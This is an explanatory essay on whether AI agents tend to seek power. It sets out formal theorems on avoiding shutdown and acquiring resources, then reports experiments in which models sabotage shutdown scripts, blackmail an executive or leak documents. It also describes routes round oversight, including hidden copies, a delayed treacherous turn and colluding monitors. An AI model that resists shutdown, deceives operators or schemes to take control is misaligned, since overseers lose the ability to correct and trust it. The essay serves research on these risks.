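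A system can defeat the purpose of an obstacle by going around it, without removing it. Omohundro considers a system whose designers give it a revulsion against changing its own code, to keep it from improving itself. The system could build other agents to run the improved code, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and change only that. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could keep a copy of itself in a solar-powered trailer in the desert, which could keep running after the off-switch stopped the original.

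An agent can use persuasion to make its operators less likely to use the switch, either honestly, by doing good work and reporting it accurately, or by misleading them. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that people's power to override a system gives it a reason to make an override less likely, if it regards its goal as settled and sees nothing to learn from correction. Whether it removes the people, complies with them, makes itself indispensable or influences them depends on how much each option would set back its goal. A goal that really includes human welfare rules out killing the overseers, but a system with that goal could still make sure that they never use their power. The argument doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, and Clark accepts that people dispute how many AI systems regard their goals as settled.

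Bargaining can give the agent part of what it wants without a fight. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that whether an AI attacks depends on how the utility it expects from cooperating compares with the utility it expects from attacking, given the chance of failure. An AI that might win but can't be confident of it therefore has a weaker motive to attack. Shulman suggests building systems whose demands are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

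Deals can fail even when both sides would prefer one to a fight. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, gives two main reasons from bargaining theory. One side may be unable to bind itself to the terms, and the two sides may not know what a conflict would cost or who would win. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes how advanced AIs might solve these problems, for instance by letting others inspect copies of them or by building a transparent successor whose goal is to carry out the deal. It adds that AIs competing hard early on might not have time to build such successors.

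A deal must also stay attractive as the balance of power shifts. Goldstein told The Debrief that conflict becomes rational for AIs when they control enough resources that their chance of success outweighs the advantage we get from having designed them to be shut down.

### Why a weak agent may cooperate until it is strong

An agent that is getting stronger can also wait. Suppose it could disable the switch today with a 10 per cent risk of discovery. Its chance of success would be 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, compared with 0.72 if it left the switch alone. In a month the risk of discovery will fall to 1 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the operators will replace the agent before then. Waiting gives 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.99, or about 0.80, so the agent waits and behaves well in the meantime. If the chance of replacement is 15 per cent, waiting gives only about 0.72, and the agent does better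 by acting now.

The "treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for an AI's change from cooperating to attacking. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines driverless cars and military robots becoming safer over the years as they become smarter. Researchers then build a general AI and test it in a closed environment. It becomes more cooperative as they increase its intelligence, so they let it out. Their evidence for releasing it is real, but they gathered all of it while the AI was too weak to gain by attacking.

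A treacherous turn doesn't require long-term deception. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum entry, describes an agent that prefers to trade with others until it can get more by force. Such an agent may never have planned anything against them. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. If it isn't yet strong enough to overcome opposition, it may keep the idea to itself.

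In another of Bostrom's variants, the AI lets its makers shut it down because it expects them to build a successor with a similar goal. It fails in a way that teaches them a false lesson and makes them trust the next system more.

The possibility of a treacherous turn makes good behaviour weaker evidence of an agent's goals, but doesn't make all evidence useless. An agent can delay only if it knows roughly how likely it is to succeed, and a weak agent may misjudge this. An agent that mistakes a 40 per cent risk of discovery for a 5 per cent one will act too early, and its operators will often catch it. If systems capable of such attempts make none, developers learn something about those systems' goals, though less if the systems can tell when they are being tested.

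### What the calculation takes for granted

The off-switch calculation gives no weight to the harm the agent does. Omohundro makes the same assumption about his chess robot when he notes that nothing in its utility function counts against murder. If the agent minds interfering with its operators, this subtracts some amount h from the value of trying to disable the switch. With d at 0.05, disabling the switch is then worth 0.81 − h, so the agent leaves it alone only if h is more than about 0.09.

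Whether an aversion stops an AI from taking over also depends on how much the aversion covers. An AI that won't lie might still find a way to take over without doing anything it counts as lying. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem but suspects it may be manageable if developers have good control over what an AI refuses to do. They could then rule out lying, manipulating people, hacking and taking over, as well as anything they wouldn't approve of at the time, which would close off most routes to a takeover.

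The agent's goal must also extend far enough into the future for removing an obstacle to help achieve it. In Carlsmith's example, an AI has ten minutes to finish a coding task. Extra computing power might help, but the AI may not have time to break into another system and use it. The time needed depends on the obstacle, since knocking a switch out of someone's reach may take only a second. Carlsmith thinks many useful tasks are too short for large-scale power-seeking to help, but some, such as helping a company grow over five years, may be long enough. An AI could also acquire a long-term goal by accident, for instance by learning a version of "harmlessness" that includes preventing harm in the distant future.

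Removing the obstacle also has to be easy and reasonably safe. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature takes this for granted by imagining a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such a system would hardly need to worry about failure, and if it had a moral objection to one route, it could probably find another. Almost any advantage of being in control would then be enough reason to take over. Without that assumption, we can't tell whether an AI would try to take over just from knowing that it would be useful.

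Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that a superintelligence could have such an advantage, especially if capabilities improve very fast. But he expects many slightly weaker AIs to exist by then, and some of them could already be securing computers and watching for intrusions. If they do this well, even a very intelligent agent may face a high d. But they could also make d much lower, because a monitoring system that shares the agent's interests can approve what it sees.

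## What the mathematical models of power-seeking prove

Bostrom derived his convergent goals informally, by considering what would help agents with various aims. Other researchers have since tried to prove that agents will seek power. A proof shows only what follows from a model's assumptions, so we also need to know how well those assumptions fit real machines and whether the theorem proves the claim on which the argument relies.

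Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together when they talk about instrumental convergence:

- **Goal Realization:** Some things, such as power, would improve an agent's chance of getting what it wants, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

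A proof that power is useful to agents doesn't show that they will seize it. Thorstad, for example, has a use for money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it. Hardly anyone who pursues money or influence tries to rule the world, partly because most people don't want to. Thorstad objects that Bostrom's definition treats Goal Pursuit as if it followed from Goal Realization. He adds that arguments for existential risk such as Carlsmith's need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is a much stronger claim than either.

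### Rewards, patience and POWER

The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper uses a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The model has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent picks an action that takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times as much. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible total of discounted rewards on average.

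Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The right path leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the agent stays for good in whichever room it enters. We don't know the rewards, so we draw one for each state independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A very patient agent can ignore the reward it collects in the corridor, because it will spend almost all its time in its end state. It goes left only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four end states, which happens one time in four because each is equally likely to have the highest.

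An agent that cares only about the next step ignores the three rooms, compares shutdown with the corridor, and chooses shutdown half the time. Agents in between give the rooms some weight, and their chance of choosing shutdown is 0.5 − 0.25γ, which is 37.5 per cent when γ is 0.5 and 27.5 per cent when γ is 0.9.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it with this formula:

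POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state whose power we want to know.
- V*(s, γ) is the discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards.
- R(s) is the reward in s itself. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't affect it.
- The average runs over the reward functions the agent might have.
- The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

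If shutdown has reward r, staying there forever is worth r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, gives r. Since r averages 0.5, shutdown has a POWER of 0.5. From the corridor, the agent can go to the best of three rooms. The highest of three random draws averages 0.75, so the corridor has a POWER of 0.75. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER, so going right seeks power here.

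The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment where one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the move that leads to less POWER is twice as likely to be optimal for a randomly drawn reward function.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also notes an odd result of its measure of power. One policy open to you is to buy the winning lottery ticket, so an agent that always finds the best policy would count as having the power to win the lottery. For agents with limited knowledge, the paper suggests a version based on the best policy the agent knows about. Under this version, an agent gains power by learning, and it may do better to avoid a branch full of options it has no realistic hope of finding.

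### What "most" means in the theorems

The one-in-four result depended on drawing every reward from the same distribution. To avoid that assumption, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards. Suppose the four end states have rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1. These numbers can be arranged in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only 6 of them. In the other 18, one of the rooms is the best place to end up. The count is the same for any four different numbers.

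In the theorems, an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards favour the action as favour the alternative. The proof pairs these rearrangements. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of one fixed room gives an arrangement that favours going right. Each arrangement that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that doesn't, so those favouring shutdown can't be the majority. The same reasoning works wherever one branch contains a copy of the other, meaning that some or all of its states can be relabelled to match the other branch.

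This result guarantees the tendency for only half of a reward function's rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, shows that the tendency is stronger when the larger set of options contains more copies of the smaller one. In one toy environment, at least three-quarters of the rearrangements of every reward function make it optimal to avoid the shutdown state. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice in the video game Pac-Man.

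The shutdown theorem applies to an agent that maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. It concerns where the agent ends up, not every step on the way. For instance, a robot will tend not to idle forever on one particular spot in a room, but it may well cross that spot. The agent can't leave shutdown, though, so an agent that wants to end up anywhere else has to avoid it altogether. The preference for keeping options open can also make an agent careful. Breaking a vase removes options, so Turner and colleagues expect optimal policies to tend not to break one straight away.

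Within this model, "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a version of Goal Pursuit for one convergent goal, avoiding shutdown, but not for acquiring resources. The paper conjectures that patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but says that nobody yet understands formally when seeking POWER disempowers others. It also states that its theorems don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

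### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems rarely follow optimal policies, and they usually observe only part of their environment. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold anyway, because researchers are always trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter meant to extend the theory to learned policies in the real world.

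Clark reports that Turner and Tadepalli extended the results to a broad class of decision-makers whose objective can be reset to any of a family of goals. Clark also describes work by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), who consider all the goals an agent could have learned that fit its training, and argue that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to practice than rearranging rewards freely, since training rules out some goals. But if shutdown never came up in training, the remaining goals include some under which shutdown scores high as well as some under which it scores low.

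Turner himself has since argued, in Clark's account, that trained policies don't optimize reward. A trained system may be aiming at something else, like the agent that collected keys. Until we know what it is aiming at, we can infer little about it from a theorem about policies that maximize a reward function. Clark thinks this caution applies to all these results, and he treats it as an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss. The caution is no reason to think that they accept shutdown, so researchers have to study the systems to find out.

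### A universe of regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), an earlier paper, models resources directly, while Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about them. Its model is a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region.

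Suppose the agent doesn't care at all what happens in one region, perhaps the one where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy still takes resources from that region if two conditions hold. First, the region must offer what they call a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns whatever resources it needs, as solar panels eventually return the energy it took to make them. Second, the resources gained must let the agent do better in the other regions than it ever could without them.

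The result extends to an agent that cares a little about what happens in the region. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them. Every optimal strategy exploits the region if the best and worst possible outcomes there differ by less than 4 in utility to the agent. If they differ by more, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will exploit the region.

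"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" describes a toy "Bit Universe" in which each region holds a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or back. Suppose regions A and B hold two zeros each, people live in B and like zeros, and the agent gets one point for each 1 in A and nothing for B. It burns both of B's bits and uses the energy to change both of A's, for 2 points. If it also gets 1.5 points for each 1 in B, it burns A's bits and changes B's instead, for 3 points. The people in B lose their zeros in both cases, because an agent that doesn't value their region uses it for energy, and one that values it differently than they do rearranges it.

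Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who think a superintelligence would ignore us because space has so much more energy. A square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores about 100 million more. However much energy is available elsewhere, the agent would leave this energy behind only if collecting it used more resources than it yielded. They give a similar answer to the hope that machines will trade with us. The agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force would, which may stop being true once it is much stronger than everyone else combined.

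Of these models, this one comes closest to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but its catastrophic result depends mostly on the assumptions that the agent can take what it wants without giving up much and that it cares too little about what happens to people. Thorstad wants evidence for the second assumption. In the theorem's terms, he leaves the bank alone because the 4 extra units aren't enough.

The agent is also unrealistically well informed, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge. Because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on, the model can represent the agent's own destruction only crudely, for instance with a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions when some region enters a certain state. The model is therefore better suited to analyzing competition over land and energy than to analyzing off-switches.

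### Dreamland and the limits of counting

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorems, and thinks many of them also apply to later work built on the same model. One objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. That would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that had already set out to disempower them, but not why it would set out to do so. An agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity can also do more if it keeps its options open. This is a strong objection to using the theorems to predict a catastrophe. It matters less for the claim that an agent has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that is the behaviour the theorems are about.

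Another objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has seven states and the corridor still has three rooms, the agent could end up in any of ten places. The same reasoning that made shutdown best one time in four makes Dreamland best seven times in ten. If the count is reliable, most agents should enter Dreamland and stay there, and developers could make AI safer just by adding harmless states.

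A defender of the theorems can reply that a clever agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy with this reply, but thinks it gives up the way of counting that made shutdown look unlikely. The arithmetic supports him. If all seven states always have the same reward, Dreamland counts as one state and is best one time in four again. But if the three rooms always share a reward as well, there are only two outcomes to choose between, and shutdown is best half the time. The figure of one in four depended on treating the rooms as three separate things an agent might want.

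That decision may be justified, because many goals concern things an agent can affect only while it is running, such as the number of paperclips. The outcomes it can reach by staying on may therefore differ in value to the agent far more than two ways of counting sheep do. But this is an assumption about the agent's goals, and the theorems were attractive partly because they seemed to need so few assumptions.

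Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can't predict how any particular agent will behave from rearranged rewards. He imagines being able to help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values the two at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who would rather rob her. If he adds blackmail and murder, at −150 and −500, helping her is the best option in only a quarter of the rearrangements. Yet adding these options doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to harm her. His upbringing and his capacity to learn what matters didn't give him random values, and he argues that training wouldn't give a superintelligence random values either.

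Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. The dispute is therefore about how far training narrows the range of goals. Thorstad thinks even a superintelligence with flawed training could reliably conclude that it would be better to remove itself than to disempower humanity. He may be right, but the system would also have to act on that conclusion, and the theorems can't establish whether it would.

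### A superintelligence with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts the idea of random goals for the sake of argument and asks what would follow. His superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires that give every possible world a number for how much Sia likes it. Before we learn anything about these desires, every world has the same expected number, each world's number is as likely to be above that expectation as below it by the same amount, and knowing one world's number doesn't help us guess another's.

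Gallow also changes what counts as an outcome. In his model, outcomes are worlds that normally include the choice that led to them, so "Sia kept calculating pi" and "Sia took a break to seize more computers and then calculated pi" are different worlds, and Sia may prefer one to the other for its own sake. He calls decisions with outcomes like these grand-world decisions. He thinks a prediction about a real agent shouldn't rule out such preferences, and that the models used by Turner and colleagues and by Benson-Tilsen and Soares rule them out from the start.

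In a single choice between any two actions, Sia's random desires are equally likely to favour either, even if the actions are seizing a power station and leaving it alone. With three or more options, or a sequence of choices, Gallow finds three biases that make some choices more likely than others.

Sia tends to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose it has three options. Two each lead to a known world, and the third is equally likely to lead to either of two other worlds. The value of the uncertain option is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be extreme than a single random number, so that option is less often the best. If Sia's desires follow a bell curve, the uncertain option is best about 30 per cent of the time, and each of the certain options about 35 per cent. Gallow doubts that this bias leads to the behaviour Bostrom feared. An agent that makes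 itself cleverer can't be sure what it will go on to do, so the bias may even make it less likely to choose cognitive enhancement.

Sia also tends to keep its present desires. In Gallow's example, it will later choose between a and b, and if it changes its desires now, it will certainly pick a. If it keeps its desires, it can choose the better of two worlds instead of being limited to one. If we draw the three worlds' values from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.

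Finally, Sia tends to choose options that allow more choices later. Suppose a game offers a different prize each day, and Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. With four prizes, the first is the best only one time in four, so Sia usually waits.

Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that far, but denies that a bias towards options that could lead to more choices is a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia chooses between a safe option, which keeps it alive but ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more possible later choices, and if Sia commits to a plan at the start, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, even though playing could kill it and leave it with no later choices at all.

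Gallow also doesn't find a general bias towards resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay it. Removing people might not give Sia more choices either, since other agents tend to make it face more decisions. Even a real bias may be tiny. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to say either.

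### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original idea. He says that an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of outcomes and of probabilities for those outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and has random goals, with no outcome given special treatment and no set of goals ruled out in advance. The table gives four precise definitions of "a wider range" and, for each, what he proves about a choice between two positions when one is more powerful by that definition.

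| What the more powerful position offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Everything the other position offers, and more | More than half |
| Everything the other offers, with room to go further in every direction | Practically certain |
| Everything the other offers after we relabel the outcomes, and more | At least half |
| Everything the other offers after we relabel the outcomes, with room to go further in every direction | More than half |

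"In every direction" is the most demanding condition. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 50 per cent, leaving 25 per cent for each of the others. In a second position, it can raise any one of them to 80 per cent. The agent does better in the second position whatever its preferences, unless it likes all three outcomes equally. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can work like this, though he admits that saying they help with every goal takes a good deal of idealization.

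Gallow warned that some definitions make the claim that power is useful true but trivial. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, it is obviously useful. A free supply of birthday candles is useful too, but nobody expects robots to collect candles. Tarsney answers that his theorems also bear on what an agent will risk. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 in its current position and 0.7 in a stronger one, and a failed attempt to reach the stronger position would leave it with 0. Trying raises its expected utility as long as the risk of failure is below one in seven.

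Most real options involve a trade-off, however, and then the four definitions may all fail to apply. For example, a restaurant might have four dishes and a chef who picks your meal at random. You can veto one dish, which leaves each of the others with a one-in-three chance, or back one dish, which raises its chance to one half and leaves each of the others with one sixth. Someone who likes everything except one dish should veto it, because that guarantees a good meal, while backing a dish gives only five chances in six. Someone who likes only one dish should back it, because its chance is then one half, compared with one third after a veto. Tarsney uses a choice of this kind to prove that no ranking of all situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. We first have to know something about how the agents' goals came about, such as whether the agents are easy or hard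 to please.

An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility can do better than that. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, so most such agents would find it tempting unless their prospects were already excellent or the attempt required a very large sacrifice. We may learn little from the theorems about a world of many competing agents, where none has a realistic chance of such power and seeking it means giving up other good things. Tarsney's results support Carlsmith's point that it matters whether a takeover would be easy.

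Power in this sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and none has taken any from the others. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it. Tarsney leaves it to future research to determine when an agent that seeks power will also try to disempower others.

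### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

Tarsney and Gallow both find that agents with random goals tend to favour options that leave them more choices later, and neither claims that real AI systems will have random goals. They disagree about whether the result supports the older claims about survival and resources. Tarsney thinks it gives them some support, because an agent that stays on could usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had been shut down, so survival adds options without taking any away. Gallow counts being switched off and staying on but doing nothing as different outcomes, and an agent might prefer to be off. On this view, survival has an advantage only if it brings enough further choices, which depends on the situation.

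Russian roulette doesn't settle the matter, because none of Tarsney's four definitions ranks the two options. Declining to play guarantees survival, while playing offers several possible futures but guarantees none of them. Gallow expects Sia to play, but Tarsney's theorems don't predict what Sia would do in this case.

The better description depends on the agent. A paperclip maximizer cares only about the number of paperclips, so it has no reason to prefer being off or idle if that number is the same either way. Tarsney's way of counting outcomes is natural for such an agent. A system that has learned to care about obeying its operators may care greatly whether it accepts or avoids shutdown, as Gallow's worlds allow. Tarsney considers agents with an aversion to seeking power, and agrees that we then can't be certain they will choose any particular option. But if we know nothing about an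 agent's goals, he sees no reason to expect an aversion rather than an attraction, so on balance such agents might still tend towards power.

Gallow and Tarsney also set different standards for what would be worrying. Gallow tests Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence, and finds that the biases support it weakly at best. He wants more empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any. Tarsney isn't sure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves, but he thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

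## Experiments that put an obstacle in an AI system's way

Researchers have tried to gather the kind of evidence Gallow wanted by giving a model a task, putting something in its way, such as a shutdown notice, and recording what it does. When a model disables an off-switch, it can be hard to tell why. It may be removing an obstacle to its goal, as the argument predicts. It may also have misunderstood its instructions, imitated familiar stories about rogue machines, or kept going because training rewarded it for finishing tasks.

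### Palisade's shutdown tests

In July 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*. In its experiment, each AI model had to solve simple maths problems on a computer and was notified partway through that the computer would shut down. The model had enough access to interfere with the shutdown program. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, interfered in 79 of the first 100 runs.

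Palisade then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction. Some readers objected that the instructions conflicted, since a model that accepts shutdown can't finish the problems. Palisade then told the models to allow shutdown even if they had not completed the task, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47 per cent of runs.

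Other changes in wording had mixed effects. OpenAI trains its models to put a developer's instructions above a user's, yet they sabotaged the shutdown more often when Palisade moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the developer's. Asking models to let "the machine" rather than "yourself" shut down reduced sabotage in o3 but not in the other models. Sabotage rose in every model Palisade tested when the prompt warned that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again if shut down. Palisade thought the models had probably worked out that the situation was fictional, so the increase may not reflect a wish to survive.

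When Palisade asked the models to explain their behavior, they often responded that they had needed to finish the task. These explanations are weak evidence of why the models acted as they did. For example, one model responded that it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to do the opposite.

Palisade later ran a similar test on thirteen models. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when their instructions did not tell them to accept it. When they were told to comply, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over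 all other instructions.

Thorstad doesn't think these results support fears of catastrophe, because the models were doing harmless maths, Palisade studied only one task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model out of thirteen. He is right that the experiment can't show what a model would do when the stakes were high. But the rates of resistance without an instruction about shutdown matter too, because most people who use an AI agent won't think to tell it that shutdown takes priority over its task.

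### Whether unclear instructions explain the result

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested that explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (July 2025). They built a close copy of Palisade's environment and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main versions, the model's next request for a problem would trigger the shutdown. They counted any other action, even looking at a file first, as a failure to comply, which was a stricter measure than Palisade's.

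| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no mention of shutdown | 7 |
| The same, plus an instruction to comply if a shutdown notice appears | 84 |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, plus an explanation of how to comply | 100 |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100 |
| The original instructions, with shutdown only after the model has finished its task | 100 |

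The clearer instructions also stopped all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. If a model never fails in 1,000 runs, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate in that exact test is below 0.3 per cent. A slightly different test could produce a much higher rate, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim their wording would work everywhere.

Gemini's written reasoning helps to explain the failures. When it had no instruction about shutdown, a third of the runs where it failed to comply included reasoning about whether the notice was part of the puzzle. When it was instructed to comply, there were fewer failures, but 89 per cent of them included such reasoning. One of the researchers later compared the test to an escape room, where a player who is told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the announcement is part of the challenge.

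Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive does, though they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. They see more evidence here of a risk of accidents than of models pursuing their own aims.

Palisade's researchers had offered survival as one hypothesis but mostly didn't find it a good explanation, and they too think the models were trying to complete a task. They dispute that clear instructions solve the problem, because telling the models that shutdown took priority over everything else didn't eliminate resistance in all of them. Rajamanoharan and Nanda confirmed in their own environment that Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than their own. Palisade's researchers add that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and that finding one doesn't explain why the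 behaviour occurred. A long search can also find prompts that produce a behaviour, so it matters how hard the experimenters searched. Palisade says it found the resistance on about its second attempt.

In the comments on the DeepMind post, one reader argued that a model that resists shutdown because shutdown would leave the maths unfinished is reasoning exactly as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. A co-author of the study replied by distinguishing this "narrow" reasoning, which depends on the task in the prompt, from a general tendency towards self-preservation that training might create. If the goal comes from the prompt, people can limit it in the same prompt.

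The two points are compatible, because Russell's coffee robot has no general wish to survive either. It resists being switched off only because it could not then fetch the coffee. The DeepMind results count against a survival drive, but not against this mechanism. They also show that these models can give a clear instruction more weight than the task. An aversion to interfering with operators would work the same way in the off-switch calculation.

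### Blackmail and leaked documents

*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, June 2025) tested sixteen models from several developers, each playing an agent that handled email at a fictional company. In the blackmail scenario, the obstacle was an executive. The agent read that he planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic wrote the emails so that honest ways of stopping him seemed hopeless. For instance, the rest of the board was out of reach, and colleagues had already failed to change his mind.

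Anthropic tested the two possible motives together and separately, with 100 runs of each model in each condition. To create a goal conflict, it told the agent to serve American interests while the agent's company was moving away from them. With replacement alone, the agent had no assigned goal and its successor would have the same priorities. With a goal conflict alone, Anthropic guaranteed that the agent would stay in place, but gave it a chance to leak confidential blueprints to a rival firm that shared its goal. The table shows the percentage of runs in which some of the models took the harmful action.

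| Model | Blackmail, with replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When neither motive was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in one run of Llama 4 Maverick. Having the compromising emails was therefore not enough to make the models use them.

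GPT-4.1 behaved much as the argument predicts. It blackmailed the executive when its replacement would work against its goal, but not when the successor would have the same priorities. Claude Opus 4's behaviour is harder to explain, since it blackmailed him in 86 per cent of runs without any assigned goal to protect. The models' written reasoning sometimes included doubts that the successor really had the same priorities, sometimes a conclusion that the model's removal would be bad for the company, and sometimes just an assertion that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspects a mixture of causes.

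Opus 4 sometimes leaked information under all eight goals Anthropic tried. The rate ranged from 2 per cent, when its goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84 per cent, when its goal was to promote individual autonomy. Direct prohibitions helped less than in the DeepMind test. With both motives present, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 37 per cent of runs even when told not to use personal affairs as leverage. It leaked in 75 per cent of runs even when told not to disclose confidential information.

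Anthropic also asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs of this version, the model wrote that the situation was real in about 107 and blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of those. It wrote that it was in a test in 324 runs and blackmailed him in 6.5 per cent of those. If it had been playing along with an obvious fiction, we would expect more blackmail in the runs it called tests. But Anthropic didn't assign the runs to the two groups, so the model may have been more likely to write that the situation was real in runs where it was already inclined to act drastically. What a model writes also may not reflect how it reached its decision.

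These rates don't measure how often a model would blackmail someone at an actual company. Anthropic revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 misbehave, and placed the affair and the planned replacement so close together that the connection was hard to miss. At the time, it knew of no such behavior in real use. The high rates in other developers' models are more informative, because Anthropic hadn't designed the prompts around those models.

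### A benchmark of instrumental goals

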